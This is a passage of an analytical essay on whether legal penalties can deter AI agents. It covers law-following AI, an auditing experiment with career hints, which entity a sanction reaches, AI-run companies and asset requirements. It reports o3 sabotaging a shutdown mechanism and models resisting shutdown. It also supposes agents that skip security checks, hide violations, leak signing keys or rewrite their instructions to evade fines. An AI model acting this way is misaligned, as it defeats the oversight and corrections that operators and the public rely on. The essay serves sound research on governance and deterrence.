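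DeBardeleben would rely on checks that work regardless of what the system cares about. The process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it, and the checks should be stricter for actions that are harder to undo.

### Obeying the law without a sanction

Nerantzi and Sartor compare their trading program to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only when it serves his interest. They mention that developers could instead build agents whose overriding goal is to comply with norms. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want the law to require that AI agents have a strong motivation to obey the law as one of their basic drives, at least where the stakes are high. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it works for but refuse an illegal order.

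An agent like this wouldn't need to expect or care about a penalty. It would resemble the people in Tyler's research who obey because they think they ought to, even when nobody could catch them. It would also have no penalty to avoid by hiding its actions. O'Keefe and colleagues see such agents as a supplement to human liability, most useful where that liability is weak. Their main example is government, since legal immunity often protects officials and the state from being held accountable afterwards. A government that replaced its staff with agents willing to carry out any order would lose the safeguard of employees who refuse unlawful orders.

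Older proposals for making AI systems follow the law assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current AI systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, and note that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law.

The purchasing experiment partly supports this, because most of the models obeyed a firm command without any fine. But several obeyed much less often when the prompt only noted that the regulation existed, and real laws rarely come as an order from the employer. A model motivated to obey the law would have to do so even when the law is just one fact among many and the employer wants the cheaper toner.

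Training might also fail to produce the intended motivation. Arbel and colleagues compare it to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors. The puppy may learn only that the living room is forbidden, and still use the bedroom. An agent might learn to refuse the crimes that came up in its training but not others. O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect agents to follow the law by default, which is why they want the law to require it. Under their proposal, the question is whether a system's training has worked rather than how to threaten the system, and penalizing the developer may be the best way to get the training checked.

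### A job offer that made models less willing to give way

If language models had something like a career to protect, they should be more willing to please people who could advance it. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested this with models playing a senior associate at an accounting firm. Each model estimated how much a client should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case, the client had recorded $850,000 and the audit team expected about $1.95 million. Someone then told the model, without giving evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low.

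In some trials, this person also hinted at a promotion or a job. Either the partner in charge of the audit mentioned that promotions were coming and that the associate was the front runner, or the client's finance chief mentioned a job opening and praised the associate's work. For comparison, other trials included a neutral sentence of similar length, such as one about the time of a team meeting. Wang ran the experiment on twelve combinations of model and reasoning level, with models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

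Nearly all of the models' written explanations mentioned the hints, but the hints made the models move less towards the challenger's view. Compared with the neutral sentence, a hint reduced this movement by 5.8 per cent of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's, or about $64,000 in the case above. It also made the models 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to a superior and 59 points more likely to describe a threat to the auditor's independence.

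In the formula, L can stand for a gain as well as a loss. If the models had valued the promotion or the job, they should have yielded more, and if they had ignored it, the hint should have made no difference. Neither happened, because the hint was evidence about the person making it. An auditor whose client hints at a job has reason to distrust the client, and under professional rules he should treat the offer as a threat to his independence. The models followed these rules quite closely. Those from OpenAI and Anthropic almost always described the client's hint as a threat, but did so far less often for the partner's hint about promotion, which the rules don't list.

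Wang takes this as an answer to the objection that a career hint means nothing to a language model. The models treated the hint as a warning sign rather than a reward, so the result is not evidence that they had a career they wanted to protect. They may have been following rules from their training about how a good auditor behaves. Wang doesn't try to explain the behaviour, and assumes that such an agent has nothing to gain or lose.

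The fall in yielding is also less certain than the other two effects. Both hints praised the associate, and praise may make a model stick to its answer. An early version of the neutral sentence said that the working papers were in good order, and that alone reduced yielding. Compared with that version, the hints significantly reduced yielding in only four of the twelve combinations. The experiment also had no human participants, so the contrast with real auditors rests on separate studies, whose results are mixed. Finally, the hints offered a benefit but did not make it an explicit bargain, so a direct threat of dismissal might have a different effect.

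A model might respond even to a direct threat without being deterred by it. If a manager tells a model that he will replace it unless it changes a figure, the model may treat the threat as evidence of a problem with the figure. A researcher who measured only whether the model's behaviour changed could mistake this response for deterrence.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping the rule the same and changing only who is harmed by a violation. A purchasing agent might read that a violation will cost the company $5,000, that it will stop the agent from completing its task, or that the company will switch to another model once the task is done. A fourth version would add an irrelevant sentence, as Wang did. If only the fine on the company improved compliance, the agent would be protecting its employer. If the threat to the task also improved compliance, that would support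 Arbel and colleagues. If the threat of replacement after the task improved compliance, the agent would be behaving as though it had a future of its own to protect, though it might still be imitating people who do. The researchers would also need to check whether the agent had started hiding its violations.

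## Whether a trained AI system lasts in a form that a penalty can reach

A threat to replace an AI purchasing agent can deter it only if whatever makes the choice would also lose something by the replacement. We can take this for granted with people, because the burglar who breaks into a house is the same person who goes to prison, even if he cares little about his future self at the time. With an AI system, whatever made the decision may no longer exist when the penalty arrives, and whatever remains may have had no part in the decision.

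Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes an agent as a script that calls a language model in a loop. The same script can call several models, and different scripts can call the same model with different memories. Pearson argues that a financial penalty works only on something that lasts from the act to the penalty and expects the penalty to leave it worse off.

### Five candidates

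An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task. It most directly makes the decision, but it usually ends when the task does.

Many agents also save notes that later instances read. A later instance can learn from them what an earlier one did and continue its plans, much as a person does after a night's sleep. But someone can edit or copy those notes, or give them to a different model.

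A model's weights stay the same from one instance to the next and last as long as somebody keeps the file. They shape every decision, but they do nothing unless a computer is running them. Arbel and colleagues compare weights stored in a folder to DNA in a test tube.

A series of model versions can last for years, although a later version didn't make the earlier one's decisions and may behave differently. The company that runs the system also lasts and employs people who mind losing money, but it may not have known what the instance was doing.

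| Candidate | Does it make the decision? | Does it exist a month later? | When would the deciding instance care about a penalty on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | Yes | Rarely | If the penalty threatens its task or its own continuation |
| Agent with stored memory | Yes, through its current instance | Yes, if someone keeps the memory | If its goals outlast the present task |
| Weights | Only while running | Yes, if someone keeps the file | If it gives weight to their survival or future use |
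| Series of versions | Only through the current version | Usually | If it gives weight to its successors |
| Company | No, but it sets tasks and permissions | Usually | If its training or instructions lead it to protect the company |

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists sanctions that legal systems might impose on AI agents, including deregistering them, confiscating their assets, and modifying or destroying them. These would have different targets. Modifying an agent by retraining it changes the weights, for example, while confiscation takes money from whoever legally owns the account. None of these sanctions can affect an instance that has already finished running.

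The same problem affects promises. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that the commitment won't discourage this if the goals belong to something other than the weights, such as an instance.

### A violation discovered a month later

Suppose an instance of a coding agent skips a required security check to finish a job sooner, and the instance ends an hour later. The company's auditors discover this a month later, after the company has switched to a newer model. Deleting the old weights would now do little harm to the company and none to the instance, which has already ended. Retraining the new model might prevent another violation, but the new model didn't commit this one. The company still exists and could be fined, but it didn't choose to skip the check.

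Suppose auditors discover 60 per cent of violations, with discovery equally likely at any time in the following 30 days. An employee who skips the check faces a 60 per cent chance of being caught while he still works there. The instance has only one hour left, so its chance of being caught before it ends is 0.6 / 720, or about one in 1,200. If it gives no weight to anything later, doubling the penalty or the auditors' success rate still leaves the expected penalty close to zero. Checking the work before the instance ends would deter it far more.

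Delaying a penalty by a month makes it slightly less unpleasant for a person to contemplate, but it can reduce the certainty of punishment almost to nothing for a short-lived AI instance, which may have ended by then.

The threat is stronger if the instance also gives weight to what happens to its successors. Let k be the weight it gives to a successor's loss, compared with its own:

expected penalty = L × (chance of discovery before it ends + k × chance of discovery afterwards)

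If the loss, L, is 10 units, the expected penalty is about 0.01 units when k is 0, 3 units when k is 0.5 and 6 units when k is 1. The expected penalty therefore depends almost entirely on whether the instance has a reason to care about what comes after it.

### Parfit on division and survival

Derek Parfit argued for caring about a successor who is not, strictly, the same person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined that surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into the body of one of his identical brothers. Both survivors wake up with his memories, intentions and character. He can't be identical to both, because they are two different people, and there is no good reason to choose one over the other. Yet if only one half of his brain had survived, we would say that Parfit had survived, so it would be odd if the survival of the other half as well amounted to his death.

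Parfit concluded that the psychological connection is what matters, and that it can hold without identity. On this view, a man about to divide into two people has reason to dread a prison sentence that awaits one of them, although neither will strictly be him.

An instance could have the same kind of reason to care about a successor that takes over its memories and plans. But separate conversations with the same weights are more like identical twins, who may have similar characters but don't share memories. The newer model in the example has different weights from the instance that skipped the check, and it shares none of that instance's memories unless someone gives it the old notes. By Parfit's argument, that instance has little reason to care what happens to its replacement.

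Parfit was also writing about people, who already care a great deal about their own futures. He extends that concern to the survivors when a person divides, but an AI instance may have no concern for its own future.

Its goals may give it another reason. Arbel and colleagues distinguish goals that anyone can achieve from goals that the agent has to achieve itself. A climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when his friend gets there. An instance that wants a user to get help has reason to protect any successor that could help the user, but an instance that wants to provide the help itself lacks that reason.

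### Which of these do models identify with?

Researchers have started to test what language models treat as themselves. *The Artificial Self* argues that a model's picture of itself affects its behaviour, and that models often start with human assumptions that don't fit them. In *Literature Review*, the reviewer jeybird248 reports that changing the unit a model identified with could alter its tendency to do harm as much as changing its explicit goals. If so, k is not a fixed property of a model.

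The LessWrong post *models differ in identity propensities* describes a test of six possible boundaries for a model's identity: an instance, the weights, all the instances running at once, the model family across versions, a character, and the model together with its memory and tools. The answer varied between models.

A related post, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, found that models generally rated coherent identities above incoherent ones, even when they never saw the two versions of an identity together. But an incoherent version of the "character" identity scored higher than the coherent identity based on all running instances, and Grok 4.3 preferred some incoherent identities to coherent ones. The models only rated descriptions, so these results don't show that a model would give anything up to protect the identity it prefers.

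*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, which changes what models say they are and checks whether their behaviour changes. Its five versions of the self are the weights, the instance, the model family, a goal and a preference. Each implies a different view of when the model ceases to exist. A model that identifies with its instance should treat the end of a conversation as its own end, while one that identifies with its family should not.

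Some evidence also comes from behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt added that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend concern to their copies. That is plausible, because a model concerned only with the current instance would have no reason to mind whether other copies existed. But the added text also made shutdown sound more dramatic. A better test would compare it with an equally dramatic prompt saying that many other copies would keep running.

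The most useful experiment on deterrence would keep the penalty the same and vary only its target: the current instance, later instances that share its memory, or the next model. If compliance varied with the target, researchers could estimate k. They would have to repeat the test with different prompts, because a threat aimed at the weights may stop working if a new prompt leads the model to identify with something else.

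*The Artificial Self* points out that an opponent may be able to rewind a conversation with an AI, which is impossible with a person. The opponent can then use whatever they learned from the AI's resistance against an earlier version that has no memory of the exchange. A company could try one threat after another this way until one worked. But rewinding also erases the AI's experience of a penalty, so the AI would learn nothing from it.

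### Penalising one copy of many

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model and can detect a violation but can't tell which copy committed it. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will even confess to Betty's offences so that Betty stays free.

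If 1,000 copies care only about themselves, penalising one at random hardly deters any of them. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, a violation adds only 0.05 percentage points to the guilty copy's own risk. Penalising every copy when a violation is detected doesn't solve this. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rule in a given week, the chance that at least one of the other 999 will bring a penalty on everyone is more than 99 per cent, so a copy that breaks the rule adds only about 0.3 percentage points to its own risk. Stigler made the same point about convicting the innocent, which weakens deterrence because people who obey the law risk punishment too.

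Copies that share a goal, and don't mind which of them achieves it, need a different penalty. Shutting down one copy removes only a thousandth of the group's capacity. If a violation advances the goal as much as 1 per cent of that capacity would, and the chance of detection is still 50 per cent, the company has to threaten to shut down more than 20 copies for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

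The company therefore has to know whether the copies share a goal, and it can't tell that just from their having the same weights. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of a model, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The copies might cooperate or compete, depending on how strictly each interprets its instructions.

### A company as the lasting target

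In 2026, according to Pearson, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and run companies. The historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what anyone could do to an entity that had no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei replied that bankruptcy or confiscation could deter an agent that valued its survival or its resources.

Arbel and colleagues try to create a target that penalties can reach with their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans would own and AI agents would run. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key that lets it act for the company. It could give other instances limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Every action would carry a digital signature, and the law would treat the action as the company's own, so the company couldn't escape liability by blaming a subordinate instance.

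This would solve part of the problem in the coding example. The signature would still identify the company a month later, whatever had happened to the instance or the model, and the company would pay. But the instance had no use for the company's money after eleven o'clock, so the penalty is more likely to influence a manager whose goals last for months. It would then have a reason to supervise short-lived instances and limit what they can do.

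Arbel and colleagues expect such managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Companies whose managers choose badly would run out of money and computing power, and the better-run ones would remain. Removing companies this way is closer to incapacitation than to deterrence, because it happens after they have failed, and it would come too late to prevent a single catastrophic act.

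Pearson's main criticism is the "incidence problem", her term for the gap between the entity that makes decisions and the entity the law holds liable. Ordinary companies have this gap too, but they contain people who can lose their jobs, their investments or, if they committed a crime, their freedom. An AI agent might be able to abandon its company and carry on elsewhere. It could also act without the company's signature, spread its activities across many companies, or leak the signing key so that a signature no longer identified anyone.

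Arbel and colleagues answer the worry about many companies by arguing that each one would cost money to register and fund. They add that AT&T doesn't create millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers, because that would get in the way of its work. Pearson doubts that this would restrain an agent with no such operations to disrupt. She is concerned with "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a responsible person or organisation, whereas an A-corp must have a known human owner.

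Both proposals therefore depend on restricting what unregistered agents can do. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and require businesses to check their credentials. Pearson would start with the sale of computing power, which every agent needs. She concedes that this would miss agents running on privately owned hardware.

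### The judgment-proof problem

Even a company that can't escape may not have enough to lose. Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if he can't pay what a court orders. Pearson credits Steven Shavell with formalising the consequence, which is that liability deters only up to the value of the assets a court can seize:

expected loss = chance of having to pay × the smaller of damages and assets

Suppose an AI-run company would gain £8,000 by breaking a rule, and all that matters to the agents running it is the company's money.

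| Situation | Chance of having to pay | Damages | Assets within reach | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | £100,000 | £20,000 | £6,000 |
| Damages doubled | 30% | £200,000 | £20,000 | £6,000 |
| Chance doubled | 60% | £100,000 | £20,000 | £12,000 |
| Assets doubled | 30% | £100,000 | £40,000 | £12,000 |
| Same assets split among ten companies | 30% | £100,000 | £2,000 | £600 |

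Doubling the damages doesn't deter the company, because it already stands to lose all it has, but doubling the chance of having to pay does. So certainty matters more than severity here, even for an agent that is neither impatient nor fond of risk. The same is true of fines on poor people, but a state can imprison a person who can't pay. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is shutdown, and it is again unclear what to shut down.

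A government could require agents to hold a minimum amount of money. In this example, a company would need more than about £26,700 for the threat to outweigh the gain. If the chance of having to pay were only 1 per cent, no amount would be enough with damages of £100,000, because the expected loss could not exceed £1,000. The threat would then outweigh the gain only if the damages and the company's assets were both above £800,000. Pearson warns that high requirements could drive activity out of the regulated system, as very strict capital rules for banks would. An untethered agent would also need money before it could register, so it would first have to borrow it or earn it outside the system.

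Insurance could cover larger harms, as it does for drivers. But insurers set premiums largely by past claims, and an agent that can change its legal identity can leave a bad record behind. Pearson concludes that asset requirements might make mostly well-behaved systems more careful but probably wouldn't stop malicious ones. An agent might also rewrite its own instructions so that fines no longer influenced it.

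### Penalties that reach people

People can't abandon their identities as easily as AI systems can. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch describe Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to buy something from an online marketplace. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy. The seizure could hardly have deterred the program, but a threat of prosecution could have deterred the people who supplied the bitcoin or hosted the exhibition.

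Abbott and Sarch think the case for punishing AI is strongest when no identifiable person is criminally to blame. For example, volunteers around the world might build a shopping program that learns to buy drugs in a way none of them could reasonably have foreseen. Punishment could mean deactivating or reprogramming the system, or it could fall on the people and companies that made or used it. Deactivation could deter developers even if the system itself could not be deterred, because a company that might lose a valuable product would have a reason to test it more carefully.

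They still reject punishing AI, because modest changes to the laws that apply to people could bring much the same benefits with less disruption. Punishing a machine could confuse the idea of criminal guilt and mislead people about who is responsible. It could also harm innocent people who depend on the system, and lead to claims that AI should have rights if the law can punish it.

Their case for relying on laws aimed at people is persuasive when a solvent company is responsible for the system, but less so for Pearson's untethered agents. Such laws are also harder to apply when ordinary users run the agents. Pearson mentions OpenClaw, open-source software that thousands of people have used to set up similar agents with similar care. If one of these agents causes a disaster, its owner may just have been unlucky, and he probably can't pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance would suit such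 owners better than it would suit the agents, because a person can't easily escape his claims history.

In the coding example, the company still exists when the auditors find the skipped security check, and it can pay a fine. Its managers decide how soon anyone checks an agent's work. A large enough fine would give them a reason to check that work before eleven o'clock, while the instance is still running and they can correct the mistake.
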